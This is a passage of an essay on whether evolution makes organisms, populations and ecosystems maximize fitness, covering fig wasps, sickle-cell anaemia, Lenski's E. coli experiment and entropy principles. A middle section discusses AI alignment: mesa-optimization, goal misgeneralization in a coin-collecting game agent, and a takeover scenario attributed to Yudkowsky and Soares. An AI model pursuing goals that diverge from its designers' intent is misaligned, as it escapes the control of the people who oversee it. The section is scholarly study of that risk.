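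Greeff and Kjellberg nevertheless think that biologists have exaggerated the fit. Fig wasps tend to lay their sons first. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) experimented on five species in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killing some mothers an hour after they began to lay. Sons made up 66–70% of those mothers' offspring, against 14–21% for mothers that lived out their lives. A crowded fig runs out of room before each mother has laid all her daughters, so the share of sons rises even if no wasp responds to the number of rivals.

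Pentz found both mechanisms. When a second mother was in the fig, each mother had more sons (about 42 instead of 27) and roughly the same number of daughters as when alone, so she was responding to the other mother's presence. With a third mother, the number of sons per mother barely changed, but the number of daughters dropped from 190 to 114 because space was short.

The mechanism also predicts mistakes that fitness maximization doesn't. The formula never gives more than half sons, but when experimenters crowd a fig with unnaturally many mothers, sons can become the majority, as we would expect if mothers lay sons first. *C. galili* mothers also raise their share of sons to 0.23 when they share a fig with a female of another species, even though her daughters are no use to their sons as mates. In the figs that Pentz sampled, 36% of *C. galili* mothers shared a fig with such a female.

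So fitness predicts the wasps' behaviour in the conditions they usually meet, but in other conditions their behaviour depends on the details of the mechanism. The strength of selection helps to explain why. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population where half of every other mother's offspring are sons, a lone mother who has only 10% sons increases her fitness by 80%. Once all the mothers have mostly daughters, fine adjustments for the number of rivals increase fitness much less. According to *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, the basic theory doesn't fully explain why several species of *Melittobia* have about 2% sons however many mothers share a patch.

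### The sickle-cell case

The fig wasps' errors are small, but inheritance can permanently keep most of a population from having the best available genotype. In sickle-cell anaemia, the earlier example, mean fitness reaches a peak even though most individuals lack the fittest genotype.

Suppose that people with two ordinary alleles (AA) have a fitness of 0.85 because of malaria, people with one sickle-cell allele (AS) have a fitness of 1, and people with two (SS) all die before having children, so their fitness is 0. Let q be the share of S among all alleles. With random mating, a copy of S has a probability 1 − q of being paired with A, and so an average fitness of 1 − q. A copy of A averages 0.85(1 − q) + q. The two are equal when

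1 − q = 0.85 + 0.15q, which gives q = 0.15/1.15, or about 13%.

As in the earlier example, the population settles where the two balance. Its newborns there are:

- 75.6% AA, with fitness 0.85
- 22.7% AS, with fitness 1
- 1.7% SS, with fitness 0

Mean fitness is 0.87, the highest that any allele frequency can give, compared with 0.85 if nobody carried S. But only about 23% of newborns have the fittest genotype, and mating keeps producing the other two.

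The prisoner's dilemma had the opposite outcome. Each organism did its best, but mean fitness was close to its minimum. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) conclude from such cases that individual and population maximization are distinct, and that any link between them will hold only in specific situations.

### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen has tried to justify the ecologists' assumption mathematically. His Formal Darwinism project connects a description of changing gene frequencies with a description of an agent choosing the best option.

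The first ingredient is the Price equation. Give every individual a score p that its offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the fraction of its alleles that are S. Let w be the individual's number of offspring, and let Δp be the difference between its own score and the average score it passes on. Then

change in mean p = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] / mean w.

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if individuals with higher scores tend to have more offspring. The second term, E(w × Δp), is the population average of w × Δp and covers changes in transmission. Grafen assumes that there is no mutation and that every allele has a fair chance of being passed on, which makes this term zero. The average score then rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

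The second ingredient, an optimization programme, comes from economics. It consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximize. Here the options are the traits or behaviours an organism might have, and the quantity is its expected number of offspring relative to the population's average. A later version that covers social behaviour uses inclusive fitness instead.

Two further notions join these ingredients. There is "scope for selection" if some possible score would change on average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some option would spread if an organism had it. Grafen then proves four links:

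1. If every individual has the best option, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all fall short of the best option equally, there is potential but no scope.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with the quantity being maximized.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best option.

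Grafen describes the result as "a secure logical foundation" for the principle that organisms act as if maximizing their fitness. The proofs also require that all individuals face the same problem and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggest relaxing the second requirement by counting the population's make-up as part of the environment. The optimum can then change from one generation to the next.

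### What the links leave out

No one in this dispute denies that the links are true, but critics object that they would be true even if organisms were usually badly adapted. Okasha and Paternotte note that ecologists assume two things the links don't address: that development allows a wide enough range of traits for good ones to arise, and that inheritance doesn't stop the best one from taking over. The second assumption fails in the sickle-cell population, but the links still hold there.

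Birch locates the gap in the phrase "scope for selection". When the sickle-cell allele is at a frequency of 13%, it has zero covariance with fitness, so no existing gene is changing in frequency. Grafen still counts the population as having scope for selection, because a gene it doesn't contain, such as one giving everyone malaria resistance without sickle-cell disease, would covary with fitness. So a population can be at a stable equilibrium and still have both scope and potential for selection.

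A population can also have neither and be far from equilibrium. In an all-AS population, everyone has the best genotype and the same fitness, so the first link applies, yet the next round of mating produces AA and SS offspring as well. Ecologists want a connection between well-adapted organisms and the points where evolution stops, which the links don't provide. The links also don't show that a population is moving towards the best option, since they hold even in a rock-paper-scissors cycle that never settles.

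Grafen had raised such cases himself, and in 2014 he granted that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links", but he replied that they are exceptional. Where the fittest genotype can't breed true, he argues, some of the links hold only trivially, as "if pigs fly, I am rich" is true because pigs don't fly. He suggests that the ecologists' needs could be met where the links hold more substantially. Okasha and Paternotte answer that triviality can't separate the good cases from the bad. In any population, individuals are all optimal, equally suboptimal, or unequal, so exactly one of the first three links has a true "if" clause and the other two hold trivially.

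Okasha and Paternotte also ask how Grafen knows that the awkward cases are rare, given that genes often interact. The success of research like the work on fig wasps might be good evidence that these cases are rare. But then that success is what justifies the ecologists' assumption, and Grafen's links add nothing to the justification. Okasha and Paternotte think the links are more useful as a set of conditions that any definition of fitness should meet.

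### The streetcar

Peter Hammerstein made a different case for the ecologists in 1996. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. Genetic details determine where the temporary stops are. But if some organisms at a stop fall short of the best trait, a new mutation that gets around the genetic obstacle can spread, and the population moves on. At the last stop, no feasible mutant can do better than the organisms already there.

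The sickle-cell population is at an equilibrium that a new mutation could end. Suppose a mutation produced an allele that protected against malaria in one copy or two and never caused disease. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1, compared with the population average of 0.87, so the allele's frequency would increase by about 15% per generation while it was rare. Eventually everyone would have a fitness of 1.

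This argument explains more than Grafen's links do, because it gives a reason for evolution to get past the obstacles. Grafen can't use it, because his proofs exclude mutation. It also depends on the right mutation occurring and on the environment staying the same until it does. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who proved related results, expect a population that has just moved into a new habitat to be near a short-term stop instead. Birch concludes that we can't learn from theory how often streetcars reach the end of the line. According to Wilson's review, Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* likewise concludes that the case for treating organisms as well adapted has to be empirical.

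The last stop needn't be a good place either. Full defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, since no cooperator can invade.

### Genes that cheat

All these arguments treat the organism as a single agent with one set of interests. Okasha thinks this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because each contributed to the same goal, the organism's fitness. We couldn't explain a person's actions by asking what they wanted if those actions served unrelated goals, and the same is true of an animal whose traits evolved to benefit different things.

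Genes inside one body mostly benefit from the same outcomes. Each of the two copies of a gene normally gets into half of an animal's sperm or eggs, so a gene can leave more copies only by helping the animal have more offspring. Some genes get into more than half, which biologists call meiotic drive.

Okasha's example is a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. A male fly has one X and one Y, and passes the X to daughters and the Y to sons. The variant carries genes that destroy the sperm carrying the Y, so the male has far fewer sperm and no sons. The variant can spread even if this leaves the male with fewer offspring. Suppose an ordinary male has 100 offspring and a male with the variant has 80. The ordinary male passes his X to 50 offspring, while the male with the variant passes his to all 80.

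Most of the fly's traits, such as its courtship, still serve its reproduction. But destroying half its sperm doesn't, so a biologist who looked for a benefit to the fly wouldn't find one. The same failure appears in the Price equation. With drive, offspring don't inherit a fair average of their parents' alleles, so the transmission term that Grafen set to zero is no longer zero. Formal Darwinism therefore assumes much of the unity that makes it reasonable to treat an organism as an agent.

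An organism's behavior can also serve a parasite's fitness instead of its own. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke reach its next host but does nothing for the ant.

Wilson objects that Okasha's condition, read strictly, would exclude nearly every organism, since almost all carry some genes that cheat. Wilson adds that we still treat people as agents despite much inner conflict. Okasha's 2022 paper is less strict. It describes the fly's disunity as partial and argues that organisms usually come close enough to unity because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict, such as fair inheritance. On that reading, unity of purpose is a matter of degree, and an observer can check how much of it a species has before relying on fitness to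 predict what its members do.

### Humans and contraception

Humans mostly have unity in this sense, but they are the best-known case of organisms whose own goals differ from what selection favours. People want food, sex, company and status. In ancestral conditions these desires tended to lead to surviving children, so selection strengthened them. It did not produce a general desire to leave as many descendants as possible, and nobody could have explicitly formed that desire before people understood inheritance. Contraception now lets people have sex without children. Ecoffet and colleagues add that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, although hunger evolved to keep people fed.

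People who use contraception are still subject to selection. If the desire for children is partly heritable, people who have more of it will leave more descendants, and human behaviour may eventually come closer to maximizing fitness. For now, though, if we assumed that people maximize inclusive fitness, we would expect many more men to donate to sperm banks than actually do. We could predict people's behaviour much better by asking them what they want.

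AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, see a warning in this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers training that produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training adjusts the system based on its behaviour on the training examples, and any goal that leads to the right behaviour there scores equally well. The system may therefore acquire a goal that differs from the training goal and leads to different behaviour in new situations. The paper's main example of this happening is evolution, which selected for inclusive fitness and produced humans, who pursue other things. Ecoffet and colleagues partly based their distinction between the selection rule and the product's own goals on this work.

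Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), stressing how hard it would have been to predict the outcome. An observer who knew that selection favoured humans who found energy-rich food might have predicted a taste for such food, but probably not a market for sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies no energy. They expect the goals of a very capable AI to be related to its training just as indirectly, and think that a world arranged to suit those goals would probably have no place for people.

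Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. The "sharp left turn" is the conjecture that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its developers' control over its goals. Evolution changes genomes. A genome sets up a brain with some built-in rewards, such as pleasure in sweetness, but the brain learns most of what it knows and wants during its own lifetime, and almost none of that gets back into the genome. AI training, however, adjusts the network that does the thinking. Pope therefore thinks training is most like a person's learning within their lifetime, while evolution is more like a slow search over ways to set up the learner.

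This difference affects the standard examples, such as ice cream. Modern people who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it. Their ancestors never tasted it, and their different experiences gave them different tastes. Pope therefore denies that this is a case of a single, fully formed mind whose goals went wrong when its surroundings changed, which is the kind of case the warning about AI relies on.

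Pope is right that evolution and AI training work at different levels, which makes evolution a weak basis for estimating how far an AI's goals will stray. Developers can also inspect a system, retrain it and reward the specific behaviour they want, while selection could only favour whatever left descendants. But Hubinger and colleagues' central point, that training can't distinguish between goals that fit the training examples equally well, doesn't depend on biology.

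Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. The experiment involved no genomes or generations, and the same network learned the wrong goal and acted on it. Such experiments are better evidence about AI than the human case is, though results from a simple game provide little evidence about how often, or how badly, a more capable system would go wrong.

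Ecoffet and colleagues accept that human goals departed from the selection rule, but they see the departure as mostly good. They imagine a designer of evolution who wanted to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and people then used it to question their own desires and build cultures with other ends. Love, justice, creativity and intellectual life would all be wasteful in a society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction. On this account, nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from going beyond what selection rewarded, and forcing a system's goals to match its selection rule could prevent the best results.

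Ecoffet and colleagues' reading depends on the aim they give the imaginary designer. A designer who wanted as many human descendants as possible would count contraception as a failure. People also judge their departure from maximizing fitness by the values it gave them, so they would probably have approved of it wherever it had led. Still, Ecoffet and colleagues identify a real difference from the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. When the selection rule is only a rough means to what the designer wants, a product that pursues something else may move closer to the designer's aim or further from it. Human history includes both justice and drug addiction, and an observer could not have predicted either from knowing that selection favoured reproduction.

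## Bacteria evolving in the laboratory: how repeatable is adaptation?

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain and put them in identical flasks of sugar solution. His group has kept them growing since, apart from a pause at 73,500 generations during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Simulating the host niche* reports a total of over 80,000 generations. Nobody chose a trait for the bacteria to evolve, so the experiment provides twelve measured records of adaptation without a stated objective.

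Each day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of every culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The transferred cells, 1% of the culture, multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, and use up the glucose before the next transfer. The bacteria reproduce by dividing and don't exchange genes, so new variation comes only from mutation. The only selection rule is that a mutation tends to spread if the cells carrying it take a larger share of each day's growth. But the researchers chose the medium, temperature and schedule, which determine what kind of cell can do that.

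Every 500 generations, or 75 days, they also freeze a sample of each population. The cells revive when thawed, so bacteria from any period can compete with their descendants or start evolving again.

To measure how far a population has adapted, the researchers mix it with its ancestor in equal volumes. They count both kinds of cell at the start and the end, using a harmless genetic marker that makes one kind form red colonies and the other white. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved cells multiply 180-fold in a day while the ancestral cells multiply 20-fold, the evolved cells double 7.49 times and the ancestral cells 4.32 times, so relative fitness is 1.73.

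Relative fitness is different from mean fitness, which hardly changes here because the daily transfers keep each population's size roughly steady. Higher relative fitness also doesn't mean that a flask holds more bacteria. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

### A forecast that worked

Fitness relative to the ancestor did not have to rise, because selection favours cells that outgrow their current neighbours. A population could in principle keep replacing one type with another without getting any better at competing against its ancestor, as in rock-paper-scissors. De Visser and Lenski looked for such cycles in hundreds of competitions using 21 samples from one population, and found no significant sign of them.

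Fitness in fact rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One levels off at a ceiling of about 1.70:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431),

where w is relative fitness and t is the number of generations. The other is a power law, which also slows down but has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095.

The power law fitted better. When they fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it still predicted the later ones accurately.

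Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, extended the test to generation 60,000 with more than 1,100 new competitions. They tested nine of the twelve populations against a fitter opponent than the ancestor to measure small gains precisely.

| Generations | Observed gain in fitness | Power law's prediction | Ceiling curve's prediction |
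|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

All nine populations gained fitness. The ceiling curve predicted far too little improvement, and the power law somewhat too little, though the power law's error was only marginally significant. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason for the slowing. They measured the effects of inserting DNA into every gene, in lineages spanning 50,000 generations. The share of harmful insertions changed little over time, while the beneficial end of the range shrank sharply.

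Relative fitness therefore works well as an as-if objective in these flasks. The researchers named it in advance, and a curve with two fitted numbers predicts its course without information about which mutations will occur. Adaptation also resumes after a disturbance. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describe an experiment in which researchers took cells from each population after 2,000 generations and switched them from glucose to another sugar, maltose. Fitness varied greatly among the populations at first, but converged on similar levels after 1,000 generations on maltose.

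### How alike the populations became

All twelve populations evolved larger cells, faster growth on glucose, and a shorter delay before growing in fresh medium. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that at least three genes had mutated in all twelve populations and several others had mutated in many, but most genes hadn't changed in any population. When the same gene had mutated in different populations, the exact change to its DNA was almost always different.

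The populations are similar in fitness but not identical. Lenski and colleagues tested nine of them and found a standard deviation in fitness of about 5%. Three had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and these were the fittest. Another population was the least fit and, contrary to expectation, also the slowest to improve. Among the remaining five, the standard deviation was below 2%, but the differences were still statistically significant.

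The populations were much less alike in abilities they didn't need in the flasks. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much as their changes on glucose.

Lenski had kept the glucose low partly to prevent groups of cells from evolving to live off one another, but in one population they did anyway. By generation 6,000, that population contained one type that grew faster on glucose but died in greater numbers once the glucose ran out, and another that scavenged from the dead cells.

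### The citrate eaters

The biggest surprise came from citrate, which the researchers hadn't included as food. The medium contains about twelve citrate molecules for each glucose molecule, following a recipe that the microbiologist Bernard Davis developed around 1950 for experiments with penicillin. Citrate keeps iron dissolved, but much less would be enough. *E. coli* can't take in citrate to feed on when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long treated this inability as a defining feature of the species.

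In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, one flask turned unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the group discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the new culture was cloudy too. Its cells could live on citrate, and genetic tests showed that they descended from the original strain.

In the older samples, weak citrate users made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500. They grew to 19% by generation 32,500, dropped to about 1% at generation 33,000, and then took over as better citrate users evolved, and the population became several times larger. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that cells that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before dying out.

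The leftover citrate resembles the simulator bugs that Krakovna and colleagues count as part of a specification, because it was a detail of the environment that changed what selection could favour. It didn't defeat Lenski's aim of finding out how repeatable evolution is, but a similar oversight could have mattered a great deal in a system built for another purpose.

### Restarting evolution from the freezer

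There were two plausible reasons why only one population had evolved citrate use. It might require a mutation so rare that only one population happened to get it, or it might depend on earlier mutations that had accumulated in this population. Blount and two colleagues tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. Cells from every period should produce citrate users equally often if the trait required only a rare mutation that could arise at any time, but later cells should produce them more often if it depended on the population's history.

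| Method | Restarts | Citrate users | Source generations of the successful cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 |
| Cells on plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000; 32,500 |
| The same with many more cells per plate, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000; 27,000; 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 |

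Only 17 of the 3,212 restarts produced citrate users, and all 17 began with cells from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers also found none among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. The largest experiment's result isn't statistically significant by itself (p = 0.08), but the combined result of all three experiments is (p < 0.0001).

The later cells' rate for an unrelated mutation was within 1% of the ancestor's, so they weren't simply mutating faster. In cells that had produced citrate users before, the estimated rate of mutation to citrate use was 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, or about one in 1.5 trillion. The ancestor's rate was too low to measure and probably below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. So the later cells' evolutionary history had made citrate use more likely to arise, but it was still extremely unlikely in any one cell.

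In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 genomes and found the change that produced the ability to grow on citrate. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that can bring citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A duplication of a stretch of DNA put a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. When the researchers made this change in a cell from generation 32,000, its descendants could barely grow on citrate and had an advantage of only about 1%. Further duplications then strengthened the ability.

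The earlier mutations affected how well this arrangement worked. When the researchers gave the ancestor many copies of it, the ancestor grew poorly on citrate, while the cell from generation 32,000 grew well with the same copies. Cells that could produce citrate users were concentrated in one of three long-separated lineages, though a few occurred in the other two. The researchers infer that at least two preparatory mutations occurred, one before the lineages separated and one after.

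Timing also mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were sweeping through the population, and a rare, weak citrate user couldn't have competed with the bacteria carrying them. Those mutations also made citrate use harmful for a time. After further mutations it became slightly beneficial again, and by then the sweeps had subsided, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

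No other population in the experiment has evolved the ability to use citrate, though researchers elsewhere have produced it through long and intense selection. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) argues that a different strain of *E. coli* would probably have evolved it quickly in all twelve flasks. If so, the ability may be rare only for Lenski's strain under his conditions. The restarts would still show that history mattered, because the cells compared came from different generations of the same population.

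### Replaying life's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had imagined an experiment like this in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. It would rewind the history of life to some distant point, erase everything that came after, and let it run again. Gould expected a very different living world, and doubted that anything like humans would reappear. He reasoned that each outcome depends on a long chain of earlier events, and that a small change in one can have large effects later.

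Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, thinks selection repeatedly produces the same few good solutions. In *Evolution* (2010), he points out that bacteria and archaea, two groups of microbes that separated long ago, independently evolved rotating motors for swimming. Species in both groups also adapted separately to very salty water and to extreme heat.

The twelve flasks provide evidence for both views. Blount, Lenski and Losos looked for a wider pattern in 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that started alike usually adapted in broadly similar ways, though there were sharp exceptions, such as five populations of algae that responded to extra carbon dioxide in two very different ways. Populations resembled one another more in fitness than in the underlying traits and genes, and the longer they had been evolving apart, the less likely they were to converge. They chose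 the studies for their variety, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often exceptions occur. These experiments also can't settle Gould's claim about humans, which concerns far longer periods and a changing planet.

### Predicting performance and predicting innovations

The flask experiments provide good support for a more limited conclusion. An observer could forecast that relative fitness would rise, and roughly how fast, but not which new ability would appear, or where and when. Lenski's group had thought it possible that a citrate user would evolve, since every flask contained unused citrate, but knowing that an innovation is possible isn't enough to predict it. Of the 30 restarts with daily transfers that began at generation 30,500 or later, close to when the ability had originally appeared, only four produced it again.

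The power law successfully forecast fitness at generation 60,000, but it was tested only in populations in which no innovation comparable to citrate use had occurred. Lenski and colleagues left out the citrate population because the usual competitions no longer gave a suitable measure of its fitness, and two others because their cells had stopped forming colonies that could be counted reliably.

Present fitness also does not always show which lineage will prevail. Blount and colleagues describe a study of another of the twelve populations, in which early members of the lineage that eventually won were less fit than members of a lineage that died out. When researchers restarted evolution from both, the lineage that had won tended to prevail again because its members were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

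Adaptation in these flasks is relatively easy to predict. The medium and schedule stay the same, so an improvement in growth on glucose usually remains useful and later improvements can add to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each generation's success changed the conditions for the next. Low glucose also keeps the bacteria sparse, which limits their effects on one another, and there are no predators or other species to adapt to. Each population has had billions of mutations, so every ordinary single change to its DNA has probably occurred many times, and its overall progress depends less on luck. The researchers also fitted their curve to 50,000 generations of measurements from populations with the same ancestor.

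The citrate users made the environment in their flask more complex by releasing other carbon compounds, which the remaining glucose specialists consumed. As a result, the success of each type came to depend partly on how common the other was.

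## Ecosystems: is there a quantity they maximize?

The flask with the citrate users had become a small ecosystem, a set of interacting organisms and their physical surroundings. A forest is a much larger ecosystem. It is a harder case than a population because it has no offspring that inherit its mix of species, so a forest that uses sunlight well can't replace other forests the way dark beetles replace pale ones. Selection still acts on the organisms in the forest, but it favours whatever helps them outcompete their neighbours, which may help or harm the forest as a whole.

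Ecologists have nevertheless proposed several quantities, called goal functions, that ecosystems might maximize. *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2016) reviews the two best known, power and entropy production.

### Maximum power

In 1922 the mathematician and chemist Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection increases the total energy that flows through living systems per unit of time, a quantity physicists call power. If some usable energy is going to waste, an organism that can capture it has an advantage and multiplies, so more energy passes through the system. Lotka expected this to continue until the flow was as large as the system's constraints allowed.

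In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed this idea into what Odum later called the maximum power principle. Hall and McWhirter explain it in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023) using a rope over a pulley, where falling rocks at one end lift coal at the other. A light load of coal rises quickly, but most of the energy is lost as heat when the rocks hit the ground. A load almost as heavy as the rocks wastes little energy but rises very slowly.

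Suppose the load weighs a fraction e of what the rocks weigh, and the speed is proportional to the difference in weight, 1 − e. The efficiency is then also e, and useful power is proportional to e(1 − e), which is greatest when e is ½. Odum and Pinkerton concluded that a system working at maximum power has about half the efficiency it could reach if it worked infinitely slowly. They thought competition would favour such systems.

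The figure of one half depends on the assumption about speed. For a frictionless pulley whose weights start from rest, power is greatest at an efficiency of about 62%. Odum and Pinkerton expected higher efficiencies to be best where raw materials are scarce.

Lotka's mechanism has a more serious gap. An organism can gain by capturing energy that was going to waste, but it can also gain by taking energy from its neighbours, which needn't increase the total. A tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light and has to use part of the energy it captures to grow a taller trunk. Hall and McWhirter, who support the principle, acknowledge that Lotka and Odum were both ambiguous about whether the mechanism works on species or on whole systems. Lotka's qualification about constraints also makes the principle hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any shortfall to a constraint that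 nobody listed in advance. Chapman and colleagues found no widely accepted derivation of this principle or the one about entropy.

Few studies have tested the principle. Odum sometimes said it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. Chapman and colleagues found only 11 ecological studies that applied it, many of them models. None of those that cited Odum and Pinkerton examined the original idea of how power varies with efficiency.

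In one field test, in Puerto Rico's Luquillo forest, Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo predicted that net photosynthesis, the energy left after respiration, would be highest partway up the mountains, and it was. But cloud reduces photosynthesis at higher altitudes and cold reduces respiration, so the difference could peak partway up even if the forest didn't tend to maximize anything. A better test would compare the forest at one altitude with other forests that could have grown there. *Multiscale analysis of autotroph-heterotroph interactions in a high-temperature microbial community* reports that the mix of microbes in hot-spring mats is consistent with maximum energy capture. This is also weak evidence, since capturing energy may simply help each microbe compete.

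### Maximum entropy production

Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. Heat Q entering or leaving something at absolute temperature T carries Q/T of entropy, in joules per kelvin. If one watt of heat flows from a surface at 300 kelvin to one at 280 kelvin, it produces entropy at a rate of 1/280 − 1/300, or about 0.00024, watts per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics requires total entropy production to be zero or more, but doesn't determine how large it will be.

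According to the principle of maximum entropy production, a system with energy flowing through it settles into the steady state that produces entropy fastest, within its constraints. The proposed explanation is that the states with the highest entropy production are by far the most probable, just as a gas spreads through a room because far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched up. Researchers have used the principle to model heat flow in the atmospheres of Earth, Mars and Titan, so it isn't specific to life.

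In *Maximum entropy production and plant optimization theories*, Dewar (2010) argues that maximum entropy production can unify several theories that predict a plant's structure or behaviour by assuming that the plant maximizes some stand-in for its fitness. One theory might use the carbon a leaf gains in a day, and another the growth of a whole plant over a season. Dewar argues that these quantities are all forms of entropy production, measured over different areas and periods. The theories would then work because plants tend to be in their most probable states. Dewar proposes "survival of the likeliest" as an extension of Darwinian evolution that applies to everything from large molecules to ecosystems.

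This would be an impressive simplification, but it has problems. *Survival of the Likeliest?* raises the possibility that natural selection prevents living things from reaching the state of maximum entropy production, because organisms compete to leave descendants, not to dissipate energy. An observer also has to know which area and period to use before making a prediction, and Chapman and colleagues found no agreement about the scale at which the principle applies. According to *Prediction of Metabolite Concentrations, Rate Constants and Post-Translational Regulation*, Dewar has argued that when a prediction fails, the fault usually lies with the model and not the principle. That may be a reasonable way to improve models, but it means a failed prediction can't count against the principle.

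### A test on food webs

Filip Meysman and Stijn Bruers made the claims about entropy precise enough to fail. Their target was a 1994 paper by Eric Schneider and James Kay, who had generalized from a layer of fluid heated from below. When the heating is weak, heat simply conducts through the fluid. Above a threshold, the fluid begins to circulate in regular cells, which carry more heat and produce more entropy. Schneider and Kay proposed that all self-organizing systems behave like this, including ecosystems. Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, separated three hypotheses:

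1. A living system produces more entropy than the same system without life.
2. If several steady states are possible, the stable one produces the most entropy.
3. If the supply of energy increases, the new stable state produces more entropy.

Meysman and Bruers tested these hypotheses on models of deep-sea mud, where dead organic matter drifts down. Consumers such as bacteria eat this matter, and a slow chemical reaction also breaks it down. One model had only consumers, another added a predator that ate the consumers, and a third had an omnivore that ate both the consumers and the dead matter. In a steady state with fixed surroundings, entropy production is proportional to the rate at which the whole system turns organic matter into carbon dioxide, so they could calculate it without working out the entropy of a living organism.

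All three hypotheses held when there were only consumers. The first also held in the other two webs, but the second failed in the web with a predator, and the second and third failed in the web with the omnivore.

The predator model shows why. If the surroundings contain 15,000 moles of organic carbon per cubic metre, Meysman and Bruers' equations and parameter values give these steady states:

| Steady state | Carbon broken down (moles per m³ per year) | Entropy production (kilojoules per kelvin per m³ per year) | Stable? |
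|---|---|---|---|
| No life | 75 | 8.9 | No, consumers can invade |
| Consumers only | 140 | 16.6 | No, predators can invade |
| Consumers and predators | 134 | 15.8 | Yes |

The predators cut the number of consumers roughly in half, so more organic matter remains uneaten. Entropy production drops by about 5%, and nothing restores it, because predators multiply whenever there are enough consumers to eat, regardless of the effect on entropy production.

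In the omnivore model, raising the food supply from 17,000 to 18,000 moles lowers entropy production from about 16.5 to 15.6. The extra food supports enough omnivores to wipe out the consumers, which were better at breaking down dead matter.

These models are too simple to show how often real ecosystems break the second and third hypotheses. But they use standard equations from ecology, and a principle meant to cover all ecosystems should still hold when a predator is added. The first hypothesis did hold, but it only compares a living system with a dead one, so it can't be used to predict which of several living communities will prevail.

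### Daisyworld

A system can also keep a quantity steady without maximizing it. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life helps keep Earth habitable, much as a body controls its own temperature. The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system, since planets don't reproduce. Lovelock invented the Daisyworld model to show that a planet could regulate itself without foresight or planning by its organisms (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, *Daisyworld*, 2008).

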